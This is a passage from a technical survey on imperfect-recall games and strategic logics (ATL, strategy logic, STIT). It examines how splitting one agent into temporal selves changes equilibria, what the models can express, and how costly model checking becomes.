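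With ordinary forgetting, dividing an agent could reduce what its selves could force together, but here the division gives them an ability the agent never had. The proof that the selves together have the same abilities as the whole agent assumes that situations the agent can't tell apart belong to the same self. It doesn't apply here because the two exits now belong to different selves.

The driver can still get home when the location is hidden from the selves. Suppose that neither self can tell the exits apart, and that each also has an "exit" and a "continue" move at the other's exit, with no effect there. If *first* always continues and *second* always exits, both strategies are uniform and the driver gets home. Since each exit has its own player, choosing a strategy for each player amounts to choosing a move for each exit.

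Gilboa's agents avoid this error because neither is assigned to a particular exit. If a further player decides which agent comes first, the two agents can't guarantee getting home. Even if one plans to continue and the other to exit, the one who plans to exit may come first. Selten's rule of one self per information set also avoids the error, but only because it gives the driver a single self for both exits.

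### Giving both selves the same strategy

Strategy logic seems to offer a simple repair, because it can bind two players to one strategy variable:

∃x (first,x)(second,x) F home

The formula means that there is a single strategy x that gets the driver home if both selves follow it. It should be false, but whether it is depends on what information the strategy can be based on.

| The move may depend on | What x can prescribe at the two exits | Formula |
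|---|---|---|
| the current state | different moves, because the states differ | true |
| the history of states | different moves, because the histories differ | true |
| the history of observations | different moves, after seeing one exit or two | true |
| the current observation | only one move | false |

In ordinary strategy logic, a strategy assigns moves to histories of states, so requiring both selves to share one doesn't restrict them here. Both can follow the instruction "continue at the first exit and leave at the second". Limiting strategies to what the driver sees isn't enough if they can use the whole sequence of observations, because its length shows how many exits the driver has reached. Sharing a strategy works as a repair only if the strategy is memoryless and depends on the current observation alone. Even then, a visible clock or kilometre sign would let the strategy prescribe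 different moves at the two exits.

A shared strategy of this kind suits another interpretation of such problems, which Piccione and Rubinstein also take from Isbell. In this interpretation, the decision maker is an organisation whose agents have the same interests but act in different places on simple instructions. A company that can give all its drivers only one rule for exits faces the same problem as the absent-minded driver.

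The repaired formula still covers only deterministic strategies, which lead to the disastrous area or the motel. The logic would need probabilities to represent the best plan. Sharing a strategy would then have to mean using the same probabilities at both exits and making a separate random choice at each.

### When the selves fail to coordinate

The opposite error is to make the selves too independent. In *Imperfect-Recall Games*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe an agent that chooses left or right twice and forgets the first choice before making the second. Unlike the driver, this agent knows whether it is making the first or the second choice.

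| | Second chooses left | Second chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| First chooses left | 1 | 0 |
| First chooses right | 0 | 2 |

The whole agent would plan to choose right both times and get a payoff of 2. If each choice belongs to a separate self, both choosing left is also an equilibrium. Each self expects the other to choose left, so switching to right would reduce the payoff from 1 to 0.

The usual refinements don't remove this equilibrium. The earlier example of selves stuck at 1 depended on a bad plan for a decision that never came up, so allowing for occasional mistakes ruled it out. Here both decisions always come up. If the other self chooses right by mistake with a small probability ε, left is worth 1 − ε and right only 2ε, so left remains better as long as ε is below 1/3. Backward induction doesn't help either, because the second self doesn't know what it is responding to. The equilibrium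 would survive even if both choosing right were worth a million. Tewolde and colleagues point out that, in general, an equilibrium between selves can be arbitrarily bad compared with the best plan.

ATL's coalition modality does not reveal this problem. Let *two* be true in states where the agent gets 2. The formula ⟨⟨first,second⟩⟩F two is true, because it requires only that some pair of strategies guarantees reaching such a state.

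Strategy logic can distinguish an equilibrium between the selves from the best joint plan. Let "≥ v" be true in final states worth at least v, and let the strategies be uniform, so that the second self can't respond to the first. The following conditions, built from the standard definitions, apply to a strategy x for *first* and a strategy y for *second*:

S(x,y) = ∀z ⋀ᵥ [ ((first,z)(second,y) F(≥ v) ∨ (first,x)(second,z) F(≥ v)) → (first,x)(second,y) F(≥ v) ]

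W(x,y) = ∀z ∀w ⋀ᵥ [ (first,z)(second,w) F(≥ v) → (first,x)(second,y) F(≥ v) ]

S requires that neither self could do better by changing its strategy alone. W requires that the selves couldn't do better by changing their strategies together, which the whole agent can do when it makes its plan. The selves satisfy S but not W if they both choose left, and they satisfy S and W if they both choose right.

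Remembering the first choice would solve the problem, because the second self would match it and the first would therefore choose right over left. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) studies how much players gain from memory and notes that the gain depends on how they reason. In this example, memory adds nothing to the payoff of an agent that already plans as a whole, but adds 1 if the agent's selves are stuck choosing left. Memory would help the absent-minded driver even under the best plan, raising the payoff from 4/3 to 4.

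### Equilibrium when others are involved

When the driver faces other players, the game may have no ordinary equilibrium. Lambert and colleagues add a policeman chasing the driver. The policeman can wait at the first exit or further along the highway, and a camera ensures that he catches anyone who takes the second exit. The driver gets 1 for escaping and 0 otherwise, and the policeman loses 1 if the driver escapes.

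Let p again be the probability that the driver continues at an exit, and q the probability that the policeman waits at the first. The driver escapes with probability

p²q + (1 − p)(1 − q)

For any fixed q above zero, this curve bends upwards as p changes, so some deterministic plan always beats randomising. But if the driver follows a deterministic plan, the policeman waits in the right place, and the driver then wants to switch. So there is no Nash equilibrium in strategies that randomise separately at each decision.

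Lambert and colleagues recover an equilibrium by extending the modified multiself approach to games with several players. The policeman is indifferent when p² = 1 − p, which gives p ≈ 0.62. A driver who controls only the present move is indifferent when 2pq = 1 − q, which gives q ≈ 0.45. At these values, neither the policeman nor such a driver can gain by changing strategy.

They define multiself versions of four equilibrium concepts, including Nash's and Selten's. Every finite game has an equilibrium of each type, and with perfect recall the multiself versions agree with the originals. Their proof uses beliefs based on how often a player reaches each decision, like the driver's 3/5. They leave open whether equilibria always exist under other beliefs.

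An equilibrium exists, but the driver does badly in it. A short calculation from Lambert and colleagues' numbers shows that the driver escapes with probability 0.38. Against the same policeman, always exiting would succeed with probability 0.55 and always continuing with probability 0.45. The equilibrium plan, p ≈ 0.62, is the *worst* one against this policeman. The curve of escape probability against p is flat there because it is at its minimum, and a self that considers changing only one move can't tell a minimum from a maximum. Lambert and colleagues recommend their concepts only where players control nothing beyond the present move. For players with more control over their future actions, they suggest allowing a single random choice of a complete plan at the start. If the driver could do this, choosing between always exiting and always continuing with equal probability would give an escape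 probability of one half, whatever the policeman did.

### Finding a stable plan

*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) explains why these problems are hard for computers too. An agent's expected payoff is a polynomial in the probabilities of its moves, as V(p) is for the driver. The paper also shows that any polynomial in such probabilities is the expected payoff in some game with imperfect recall. Finding the best plan is therefore as hard as maximising an arbitrary polynomial over the possible probabilities.

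They compare the best plan with two kinds of equilibrium between selves, which differ in what a self takes its own choice to affect:

- In a **causal equilibrium**, no self gains by changing its move on a single visit to a situation. The name comes from causal decision theory, which evaluates a choice by what it brings about. This is the modified multiself approach.
- In an **evidential equilibrium**, no self gains by changing its rule for one situation on every visit, past and future. Evidential decision theory treats a choice as evidence about what the agent does elsewhere.

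Every optimal plan is an evidential equilibrium, and every evidential equilibrium is a causal one. The two kinds of equilibrium coincide when there is no absentmindedness, so in the left-right example, both selves choosing left is an equilibrium of both kinds. If an agent has only one information set, as the driver does, the evidential equilibria are exactly the optimal plans.

In the single-agent results below, "rough" precision means that the running time may grow as a power of 1/ε, where ε is the permitted error, and "high" precision means that ε can be exponentially small.

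| Goal | Rough precision | High precision |
|---|---|---|
| Best plan | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Evidential equilibrium, with a fixed limit on moves per situation | polynomial time | PLS-complete |
| Causal equilibrium | polynomial time | CLS-complete |

PLS contains problems that a computer can solve by repeated local improvements, though it may need a huge number of them. CLS is a part of PLS that researchers believe to be easier. Without the limit on the number of moves, no polynomial-time algorithm can find even an approximate evidential equilibrium, under standard assumptions.

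The gap widens with several players. Tewolde and colleagues (2024) show that a causal equilibrium always exists and that finding one is PPAD-complete, as is finding a Nash equilibrium in an ordinary game. An evidential equilibrium may not exist, and deciding whether one does is harder than NP under widely believed assumptions. They ask whether this makes causal reasoning more suitable for agents with limited computing power. The example of the driver facing the policeman is a reason for caution, because the equilibrium that is easier to find can be one that no planner would choose.

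A player has A-loss recall if everything it forgets can be traced to forgetting its own earlier moves, as in the example with left and right. With A-loss recall, a single agent's best plan can be found in polynomial time. *Simplifying imperfect recall games* (2025) extends this result to more games and shows how to turn any game without absentmindedness into an equivalent one with A-loss recall. The conversion can't always be fast, or it would give a fast method for NP-hard problems.

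*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests algorithms on 61 problems. In some, an AI system can't tell whether it is in a simulated test or the real world, and doesn't remember earlier tests. In others, a system must forget private data. A commercial program that searches for the best plan failed on all but tiny problems, so the comparison focused on causal equilibria.

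The usual method, gradient ascent, repeatedly adjusts the probabilities in the direction that increases the payoff. Regret matching instead keeps a running total for each move of how much better it would have done than the current mixture, then chooses moves in proportion to their positive totals. Regret matching was often faster by orders of magnitude, and its plans were at least as good and sometimes better. But both methods look for causal equilibria, so either can still settle on left when the agent would do better by choosing right both times.

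## Which facts about a single continuing agent does the encoding leave out?

The agent that settles on left has the same equilibria as two strangers who share a prize, because the model doesn't record that one agent makes both choices. To show that a fact is missing in this way, it is enough to describe two situations that differ in that fact but have the same game structure. Every formula then has the same truth value in both. (The comparisons below follow from the standard definitions, except where they come from a named source.)

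### The same person or a stranger

The encoding does not record whether the earlier and later players are the same person. Suppose someone accepts a paper for review today and has to review it next week. If a stranger with the same moves and the same information reviewed it instead, the game structure would be the same, so every formula of ATL and strategy logic would keep its truth value.

*Bisimulations for Verifying Strategic Abilities with an Application to the ThreeBallot Voting* (2022) defines a game structure with imperfect information, and nothing in that definition records whether two players are the same agent.

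If no review arrives, the reviewer in the first situation has broken a promise, while the person in the second has only relied on someone else. Adding preferences to the model wouldn't distinguish the two situations, since the substitute might want exactly what the reviewer's later self would want.

To repair this, we can add a relation that links the selves of one agent and let formulas refer to it. The modeller then has to decide which players to link, and that can be the point in dispute. *PLATO* (2026) distinguishes systems that agents can join or leave from systems in which an agent's own goals, preferences or capabilities can change. A program update fits either description, because we can regard it as one program replacing another or as a single program that changes. In ATL, both descriptions lead to one player for the old version and one for the new.

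### Selves that always choose alike

The encoding leaves out the fact that two runs of the same procedure on the same data make the same choice. Suppose one journal runs a program on Monday and again on Thursday to choose between two reviewers, Ann and Ben, with the same procedure and data both times. Another journal uses two unrelated programs. For both journals, the encoding gives *Monday* and *Thursday* two moves each, and the game structure contains all four combinations. The formula ⟨⟨Monday,Thursday⟩⟩F different, which means that the two runs can together choose different people, is therefore true for both journals, although the first journal's program always chooses the same person.

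Binding both runs to one strategy variable, as with the driver's two exits, restricts a particular formula but leaves the impossible plays in the model. Catta, Galimullin and Murano (2025), in *First-Order Coalition Logic*, show that such sharing can let a language distinguish more structures. They compare two structures, each with two agents and two actions. In one, the agents leave a state if they choose the same action, and in the other, if they choose different ones. No formula of Coalition Logic, the part of ATL whose only temporal operator is X, distinguishes the two, because in both structures the agents can leave by acting together but neither agent alone can force this. A formula that assigns the same action to both agents does distinguish them. However, no algorithm can decide for every formula of this richer logic whether it is true in some model.

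The assumption that players choose independently is explicit in STIT logic, a philosophical logic of agency named after the phrase "seeing to it that". It represents a choice as a set of histories, each a complete course of events. In *Embedding Alternating-time Temporal Logic in Strategic STIT Logic of Agency*, Broersen, Herzig and Troquard (2006) state the condition that, however each agent chooses at a given moment, at least one history is compatible with all their choices. An agent's choice therefore cannot remove any option that another agent has at the same moment.

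*Monday* and *Thursday* never choose at the same moment, so this condition doesn't rule out a link between them. *CTL.STIT* (Broersen 2010) applies the condition to whole strategies, so that from any state, every combination of strategies must be compatible with some history. This version rules out the link, because *Monday* can plan to choose Ann while *Thursday* plans to choose Ben. ATL also lets players combine their strategies freely.

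One repair is to remove the impossible plays, so that after *Monday* chooses Ann, *Thursday* would have only the move that chooses Ann. But this structure also represents a journal where Monday's choice locks in Thursday's. It makes the formula ⟨⟨Monday⟩⟩F both-Ann true, as if *Monday* controlled *Thursday*, when the same procedure produces both choices.

If the two runs happen in the same step, removing combinations means giving up the standard definition of a game structure. Li and Ju (2024), in *A minimal coalition logic*, define models in which the moves available to one agent can depend on what others do at the same time. Their simplest example is a room with two people and one chair. Either person can sit, but they can't both sit. In these models, one law of ATL no longer holds:

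(⟨⟨A⟩⟩X φ ∧ ⟨⟨B⟩⟩X ψ) → ⟨⟨A∪B⟩⟩X(φ ∧ ψ), where A and B have no members in common.

The law means that separate coalitions can together achieve whatever each can achieve alone. If two runs of the program always match, the first can ensure that both choose Ann by choosing Ann, and the second can ensure that both choose Ben by choosing Ben. They can't ensure both results together, so the law fails. "Can ensure" has a weaker meaning here, because each run's move is available only if the other makes the matching move.

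Chen and Ju (2025), in *Seven kinds of equivalent models for generalized coalition logics*, mention earlier objections to independence by Marek Sergot and by Royakkers and Hughes. A natural defence is to treat moves as attempts, since two people can both *try* to sit on one chair even if only one can succeed. Li and Ju reply that every combination would then be available, which makes the notion of availability trivial, and that it may be undetermined who gets the chair. *Completeness of coalition logics with seriality, independence of agents, or determinism* (2024) accepts that independence is reasonable for attempts, and for games such as paper, rock, scissors. Treating moves as attempts doesn't help with the matching programs, however, because a shared procedure limits which attempts ever occur together.

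Kristine Harjes and Pavel Naumov study another kind of dependence in the *Proceedings of the 1st International Workshop on Strategic Reasoning* (2013). In their logic, one player determines another if knowing the first player's strategy in a Nash equilibrium reveals the second's. The two selves who choose left or right determine each other in this sense, because both deterministic equilibria consist of matching choices. In another game, three players each pick 0 or 1 and all win if the sum is even. Any two of them determine the third, but no single player determines another. This dependence comes from the payoffs and could disappear if they changed, whereas the two runs of one program match regardless of the payoffs.

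### "Whoever I am then"

Suppose a program can install an update today. If it does, the new version is in charge tomorrow, and otherwise the old one still is. Its developers want to know whether the old version can make sure that *whoever is in charge tomorrow* will be able to finish a task. ATL has only fixed names for players, so the modeller has to add propositions that mark who is in charge and write a clause for each version:

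⟨⟨old⟩⟩X[(old-in-charge → ⟨⟨old⟩⟩F done) ∧ (new-in-charge → ⟨⟨new⟩⟩F done)]

Ten possible versions require ten clauses, and if each clause contains a similar claim about the next successor, the formula needs a hundred. A formula of quantified coalition logic can instead refer to some coalition with a given property. According to Catta and colleagues, such formulas can be exponentially shorter than those of Coalition Logic but can't express anything that Coalition Logic can't.

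Adding roles to the model doesn't let formulas refer to whoever holds a role, such as being in charge. In *Concurrent Game Structures with Roles*, Pedersen, Dyrkolbotn and colleagues (2013) assign every player a role in each state. The role determines which moves the player can choose, and the next state depends only on how many players in each role choose each move. This makes the model smaller. For ten identical sensors that each either signal or don't, it needs only 11 possible counts instead of 1,024 combinations. But the players and their names stay fixed, and Pedersen and colleagues prove that exactly the same ATL formulas are true as in the corresponding ordinary structure.

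Even a formula with a clause for every version leaves out something that a first-person sentence expresses. Suppose the new version reads an instruction that version 2 must send a report. In one situation it knows that it is version 2, and in another it doesn't. In both cases it knows exactly what state the world is in, unlike the driver, who may be at either exit. The sentence "*new* knows that *new* must send the report" is also true in both, so the usual model of knowledge doesn't distinguish them.

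Wang and Seligman's *When Names Are Not Commonly Known* (2018) traces a similar problem to the assumption that everyone knows whom each name refers to. In their example, Charles sees Bob kill Adam and can identify both men to the police, but may not know the answer to "Did Bob kill Adam?" because he doesn't know their names. Their logic allows a name to refer to different people in different possible situations. *Egocentric* logics, a term from the philosopher Arthur Prior, go further. As *De Re and De Dicto Knowledge in Egocentric Setting* (2023) explains, their formulas express properties of agents rather than of possible worlds. "Must send the report" can then be true of one agent and false of another in the same world, without any name.

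We could combine this idea with ATL by evaluating each formula at a state and a player. "My successor" would then refer to the player who continues that player's life at a later state. But the modeller would have to specify who continues whom, and so would again have to decide which selves belong to one agent.

### Successors that a choice creates

A present self may also decide how many successors there will be. Suppose *now* can copy a program, so that two copies run next week instead of one. The list of players is fixed, so the modeller has to include both copies from the start and leave the second inactive unless *now* creates it. The same structure also represents a second program that existed all along and that *now* only switched on, so no formula can distinguish the two cases.

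The modeller has to make a similar decision when two programs merge. Either one program continues while the other waits forever, or a third player takes over from both. If program 1 continues, ⟨⟨program 1⟩⟩F p can be true after the merger. If a third player takes over, program 1 has no more choices, so the formula is true only if p will come about whatever the other players do. The editing operators of Galimullin and colleagues can add states, but they keep the same finite set of players, so they can't introduce this third player.

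De Masellis and Goranko (2019), in *Logic-based Specification and Verification of Homogeneous Dynamic Multi-agent Systems*, extend ATL to systems whose agents enter and leave. The set of potential agents may be infinite, but only finitely many are present at each step. Formulas give the number of agents instead of naming them. For example, a formula can express that a commander with C defenders can hold a fortress against at most V invaders. Formulas can also quantify over these numbers.

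However, this logic requires agents to be interchangeable. They all have the same actions in any given state, and only the number of agents performing each action affects what happens next. Agents differ only in whether they are under the system's control. This may suit identical copies of a program, but no formula can pick out the original. De Masellis and Goranko also remark that agents who appear and disappear seem technically reducible to agents who are always there and sometimes do nothing, so even this logic doesn't distinguish creating an agent from waking one that already exists.

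Other approaches leave out less. *SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes methods for systems in which an unlimited number of agents can join and leave, but each agent has a type. One of these methods can verify strategic abilities. *Modularity and Openness in Modeling Multi-Agent Systems* (2013) separates agents from their names, so its models can refer to agents that aren't present yet.

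*PLATO* also reports that researchers came to measure a system's openness by how complex it is to add or remove an agent. By this measure, a fixed list of players is less limiting than it seems, because a new self can wait in all the existing states, and the modeller only has to add the states where it acts and the moves that lead to them.

### What a self actually does

Two reviewers with the same options both accept, and then one writes the review while the other idles. At the accepted state, ⟨⟨later⟩⟩F good and ⟨⟨later⟩⟩F none are true for both. As Broersen, Herzig and Troquard point out in *A STIT-extension of ATL*, ATL can express that a strategy exists but not that anyone is performing it.

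STIT logic evaluates a formula at a moment *on a particular history*, so it takes into account what the agents do. Its two basic operators have these truth conditions:

- [A cstit: φ] is true if φ is true on every history that A's present choice leaves open.
- [A dstit: φ] is true if, in addition, φ was not already settled, meaning that φ is false on some history through the same moment.

The "c" stands for Chellas, after whom the operator is named, and the "d" for "deliberative". Applied to the review example with φ as F good, the deliberative operator gives these verdicts:

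| Moment and history | *Now* sees to it | *Later* sees to it |
|---|---|---|
| Offer, when *now* uses the lock | yes | no |
| Locked | no | no |
| Offer, when *now* pays a deposit and *later* writes | no | no |
| Deposit paid, when *later* writes | no | yes |

In ATL, *later* can guarantee a good review both after the lock and after the deposit. The deliberative operator attributes the good review to *later* only after the deposit, where *later* could have idled. After the lock, *now* has already settled the review.

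When *now* pays a deposit, the two selves don't at the offer see to the review, even as a group, because a choice covers only the present move. Giving them joint credit at that point requires a version of STIT for whole strategies. But a history may not show which strategy someone was following: if *now* declines, nothing that happens afterwards shows whether *later* would have written the review.

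Broersen and colleagues therefore evaluate formulas at both a state and a strategy. They split the ATL modality into "A has a strategy such that" and "by performing it, A ensures that". If A is ensuring a result, then A is able to ensure it, but the converse does not hold.

Broersen and colleagues also consider whether it makes sense to describe someone as performing a long strategy now, since a person on the way to the station can always change their mind and stop for a beer. They answer that committing to a strategy presupposes an idea of what performing it would be. A divided agent complicates this answer, because the player *now* can perform only its own part. To describe the reviewer as carrying out the whole plan, a formula has to refer to both selves' strategies.

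ATL with strategy contexts can express this because it records which players are following which strategies. In *ATL with contexts*, Troquard and Walther define "A strategically sees to it that ψ" to mean that, once every player outside A is released from its strategy, ψ is true in every outcome of the strategies that remain.

In variant 1, suppose the context is that *now* accepts and *later* writes. At the offer, the two selves together see to it that a good review appears, but neither does so alone, because *later* might idle if released and *now* might decline. At the accepted state, *later* sees to it alone. This is false if *later*'s strategy is to idle, so the formula does distinguish the two reviewers.

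The definition is less clear when ψ contains claims about what players can do, because whether those claims are true may depend on which strategies are still in force. Troquard and Walther describe four versions that differ on this point. They also prove that, if models may have infinitely many states and moves, no algorithm can decide for every formula of the logic whether it has a model. As with CATL, the prediction of *later*'s strategy has to come from outside the logic.

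ATL formulas leave out what an agent is actually doing. In Broersen's *CTL.STIT*, a formula about what an agent is doing can be the condition of an ordinary "if" sentence, such as "if agent 1 is keeping a communication channel open, agents 2 and 3 can reach an agreement". CATL expresses similar conditions by naming strategies. Broersen also has in mind moral and legal rules, such as "if you drive your car, you have to carry your licence", because what someone ought to do may depend on what they are actually doing.

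### Reasons to leave facts out

A model can omit facts that make no difference to the question at hand. For example, Broersen and colleagues prefer models without names for actions because those names never appear in ATL formulas. Similarly, an editor who wants to know whether accepting *guarantees* a review doesn't need to know who will write it. The answer is no whether the player is a reviewer, a substitute or a program with the same moves. But to decide whom to blame for a missing review, the editor needs to know whether *now* and *later* are the same person.

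Treating the selves as independent also gives correct answers to some questions. Hidden links between selves can only rule out combinations of moves, and restricting *later* never reduces what *now* can force alone. However, *now* may be able to guarantee more than the encoding shows, and the selves may be able to achieve less as a coalition. For example, the program never carries out the joint strategy that makes ⟨⟨Monday,Thursday⟩⟩F different true.

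Mathematicians can sometimes prove that an omission is harmless. *Representation theorems for actual and alpha powers over general concurrent game frames* (Chen, Ju and Ågotnes, 2026) explains how this works for Coalition Logic. Marc Pauly, who introduced the logic, characterised exactly which patterns of forcing power can arise from games. The truth of a Coalition Logic formula depends only on what coalitions can force, so a modeller can keep this information and discard the actions.

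They also give an example where forcing power isn't enough. Robot *a* can open a gate, close it or delegate the decision to robot *b*, while *b* simultaneously chooses whether to open or close it. In one version, delegating lets *b*'s choice decide, while in the other it always closes the gate. Every coalition can force the same results in both versions, because *a* can open or close the gate itself and *b* can force neither alone. But *a* can leave the decision to *b* only in the first version. An earlier self might care about this difference if it wants its successor to be free to choose.

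*Socially Friendly Coalition Logic* can express the difference. Its operator means that a coalition has an action that guarantees one result while leaving the other agents able to bring about each of several alternatives. Chen and colleagues report a complete set of axioms for this logic with two agents, but not with more than two.

Ordinary ATL can express this delegation without the extra operator when the selves act one after the other. If *b* decides in the step after *a* delegates, the formula ⟨⟨a⟩⟩X(⟨⟨b⟩⟩X open ∧ ⟨⟨b⟩⟩X closed) is true exactly when delegation works.

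## Can these questions be checked by machine, and at what cost?

The review example is small enough to check by hand, but a model of an agent with many selves usually isn't. Whether a computer can check such a model depends on the logic, how the model is written and how much the players can see.

### What each logic costs

The standard algorithm for ATL evaluates the innermost parts of a formula first and uses the backward computation for each modality. Its running time is proportional to the number of transitions in the model times the length of the formula. Laroussinie, Markey and Oreiby point out in *On the Expressiveness and Complexity of ATL* that the transition table can grow exponentially with the number of players, because it has an entry for every combination of moves. A modeller can avoid writing out the table by giving each state a short list of conditions on the players' moves,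 with a next state for each condition. This makes the model's description smaller, but the algorithm then needs more computation to find out what a coalition can force in one step.

Many tools also describe the states compactly. With n yes-or-no variables, a short description can represent 2ⁿ states. In *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Systems*, He, Mittelmann and colleagues (2026) stress that an algorithm can be fast relative to the number of states but slow relative to the length of the description the user typed in.

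The table assumes perfect information. "Complete" means that a problem is also among the hardest in its class.

| Logic | How the model is given | Cost | In plain words |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATL | in full | P-complete | polynomial time |
| ATL | compact transitions | Δ₃ᴾ-complete | polynomial time, with free answers to questions like "is there a choice that works against every reply?" |
| ATL | compact states and transitions | EXP-complete | exponential time |
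| ATL with Dependent Strategies | in full | in P | polynomial time |
| ATL with Dependent Strategies | compact transitions | PSPACE-complete | a polynomial amount of memory, but possibly exponential time |
| ATL with irrevocable memoryless strategies | in full | NP-hard and in Δ₂ᴾ | polynomial time, with free answers to questions like "is there a strategy that works?" |
| ATL* | in full | 2EXPTIME-complete | doubly exponential time |
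| ATL with strategy contexts | in full | k-EXPTIME-complete for k nested strategy quantifiers | a tower of k exponentials |
| Strategy logic | in full | non-elementary | no fixed number of exponentials is enough |

In a note at the head of their 2007 paper, Ågotnes and colleagues correct their result for irrevocable strategies, restricting it to formulas in positive normal form, where negation applies only to basic propositions. This excludes formulas that deny a later self an ability, such as ⟨⟨now⟩⟩X ¬⟨⟨later⟩⟩F good. The restriction makes sense because, when a negation precedes an inner modality, the algorithm has to find a strategy for the outer coalition that defeats *every* strategy of the inner one. It can't confirm this by guessing a single good strategy for each coalition.

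For ATL with Dependent Strategies, Newman and colleagues show that the computational complexity of checking compact models depends on how often the order of choice switches between the coalition and its opponents. If the number of players is fixed, the problem is in both NP and co-NP, so a computer can quickly check a suitable proof of a yes or no answer.

The time and memory needed to model-check strategy logic depend mainly on the formula. Mogavero and colleagues prove that for any fixed formula, the running time is polynomial in the size of the model. But a formula that alternates k times between "there is a strategy" and "for every strategy" can require k-fold exponential memory. Laroussinie and Markey find a similar pattern for strategy contexts, where each further level of nested strategy quantifiers can add another exponential.

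### A review that takes ten periods

To see what splitting adds, suppose the reviewer in variant 1 has ten periods, each with its own self. The first self accepts or declines. If it accepts, each later self either writes the review or puts it off. If the tenth self puts it off, the editor gets no review.

Dividing an agent by time requires time-stamped states, which in the worst case multiplies the number of states by the horizon. For Variant 1, this would turn five states into 50. However, only the accepted state needs copies, because the offer occurs once and nobody has a choice in the final states. The model therefore has ten players and 13 states: the offer, nine copies of the accepted state and three results.

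The model has only 23 transitions, two from each of the ten decision points and one loop at each result. Splitting the agent into selves adds none, because every inactive self has a single move. But this depends on the definition, and *Strategy Logic with Imperfect Information* (Berthon, Maubert and colleagues, 2020) gives every player the same actions in every state. With two actions and ten players, the transition table then has 1,024 entries per state and 13,312 in all, although most differ only in moves that have no effect.

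Checking one ATL formula in this model is trivial, but ten selves can form 1,024 coalitions. A modeller who wants to know which of them can guarantee a good review may have to check them all, though here the answer follows a simple pattern. The 511 coalitions that succeed are those that contain the first self, who has to accept, and at least one later self, who can write the review if nobody has done so earlier.

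The number of states grows much faster if each state has to record more of the past. Suppose each later self chooses to work or rest, and the quality of the review depends on exactly which periods the reviewer worked in. The second period then needs one state, the third two, the fourth four, and so on up to 256 for the tenth. Those periods need 511 states in total, and the offer and the three results bring the total to 515.

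A compact description can hide this growth, because the number of variables rises much more slowly than the number of time stamps. Four yes-or-no variables are enough for a clock that counts ten periods, and ten are enough for a thousand.

In strategy logic, whether adding selves increases the number of quantifier alternations depends on the question. The formula for the sophisticated reviewer has existential quantifiers over a strategy for each self, followed by universal quantifiers over the alternatives. Extending it to ten selves makes it longer, but it still has just one alternation. By contrast, a formula that begins ∃x₁ ∀x₂ ∃x₃ and continues this way for ten selves has nine. Backward induction can also answer the question about the sophisticated reviewer with much less computation, since it needs only one pass through the 13 states.

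Even then, the complexity needn't be a tower of nine exponentials. Mogavero and colleagues identify a one-goal fragment, in which each block of quantifiers assigns a strategy to every player and is followed by a single goal. Model checking for this fragment is 2EXPTIME-complete, like ATL*, however many times the quantifiers alternate. This is because a strategy's move after a given history needs to depend only on what the strategies quantified before it do along that history. Nash equilibrium falls outside the fragment because defining it requires comparing several goals under the same strategies.

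### Selves who cannot see everything

He and colleagues compare the costs for players who have imperfect information and use uniform memoryless strategies.

| Question | Model in full | Compact model |
|---|---|---|
| One step ahead, objective ability | P | PSPACE |
| One step ahead, subjective ability | between NP and Δ₂ᴾ | P^NEXP-complete |
| ATL, either kind of ability | Δ₂ᴾ | P^NEXP-complete |
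| Strategy logic with knowledge | PSPACE-complete | AEXP(poly)-complete |

P^NEXP is the class of problems solvable in polynomial time by an algorithm that can get answers, in one step each, to questions whose solutions may be exponentially long, such as a uniform strategy for 2ⁿ states. AEXP(poly) is the class of problems solvable in exponential time by an algorithm that can switch a polynomial number of times between requiring that some choice succeeds and requiring that every choice does. The P^NEXP result corrects an earlier claim by Huang, Chen and Su that ATL was NEXP-complete in this setting.

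For one-step questions about compact models, subjective ability is much harder to check than objective ability, because the same move has to work in every state the player considers possible.

These problems are all decidable, meaning that some algorithm always gives the correct answer eventually. If players also have perfect recall, the problems remain decidable for a coalition with one member. The algorithm tracks the set of states that the player considers possible and treats each such set as one state of a new game with perfect information. A model with n states has at most 2ⁿ such sets. Berthon and colleagues cite John Reif's result that deciding whether one player can force a goal such as F p against a single opponent is then EXPTIME-complete. For single-member coalitions more generally, *Asynchronous Agents with Perfect Recall* (Gurov, Jamroga and colleagues, 2024) reports complexities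 ranging from EXPTIME-complete to non-elementary.

This approach doesn't work when two coalition members observe different things, because what one should do may depend on what the other has seen, on what the other thinks the first has seen, and so on. Dima and Țiplea show in *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable* that no algorithm can handle every such case. Earlier papers had announced the result based on unpublished work by Mihalis Yannakakis, but nobody had published a formal proof.

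Their proof uses three players. Players 1 and 2 form the coalition and have different observations, while player 3 opposes them and sees everything. For any Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer, Dima and Țiplea construct a game in which

⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩G ok

is true if and only if the machine never halts. Since no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary Turing machine halts, none can decide whether such formulas are true.

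The game spreads the machine's tape over many possible plays, and player 3's choices determine which cell a play represents. Intermediate plays link the plays for neighbouring cells, looking like one neighbour to player 1 and like the other to player 2. Because strategies are uniform, each player must make the same move in plays that look the same to that player. This lets players 1 and 2 pass information such as "the machine's head is moving right" from one play to the next. They can keep *ok* true only by simulating the machine correctly, and once it halts they have no correct move left.

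### When splitting crosses the line

Splitting an agent can therefore turn a decidable question into one that is undecidable in general. Suppose a shop's program has a day version and a night version that alternate for as long as the shop exists. The day version sees customers' orders, the night version sees deliveries, and neither can read the other's records. If we model the program as a single player that sees and remembers everything, an algorithm can determine whether it can always keep the shop supplied. Splitting it into two players with separate observations creates the kind of coalition used in the undecidability proof, with customers and suppliers as the opponents.

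Dima and Țiplea's players move simultaneously and the two versions take turns, but this difference doesn't help. Their game can be changed so that player 1 moves first and player 2 moves next without seeing what player 1 did. The coalition can force the same goals as before. (This step and the next two results follow from the definitions.)

Dividing an agent by time is less likely to make checking undecidable. Checking goals such as F p and G p remains decidable if only one member of a coalition acts forever, as when *now* chooses the first dinner and *later* chooses all the others. *Now* has finitely many strategies, so the algorithm can try each one and solve the remaining problem for *later* alone. The undecidability proof does not apply because it requires two players who both keep acting forever.

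A finite horizon also restores decidability, because every self then has finitely many strategies and a computer could in principle test all the combinations. This may not help much in practice, because the number of combinations can be enormous. In the ten-period model with 515 states, the undivided reviewer has 512 decision points with two moves each, which gives 2⁵¹² deterministic plans, or more than 10¹⁵⁴.

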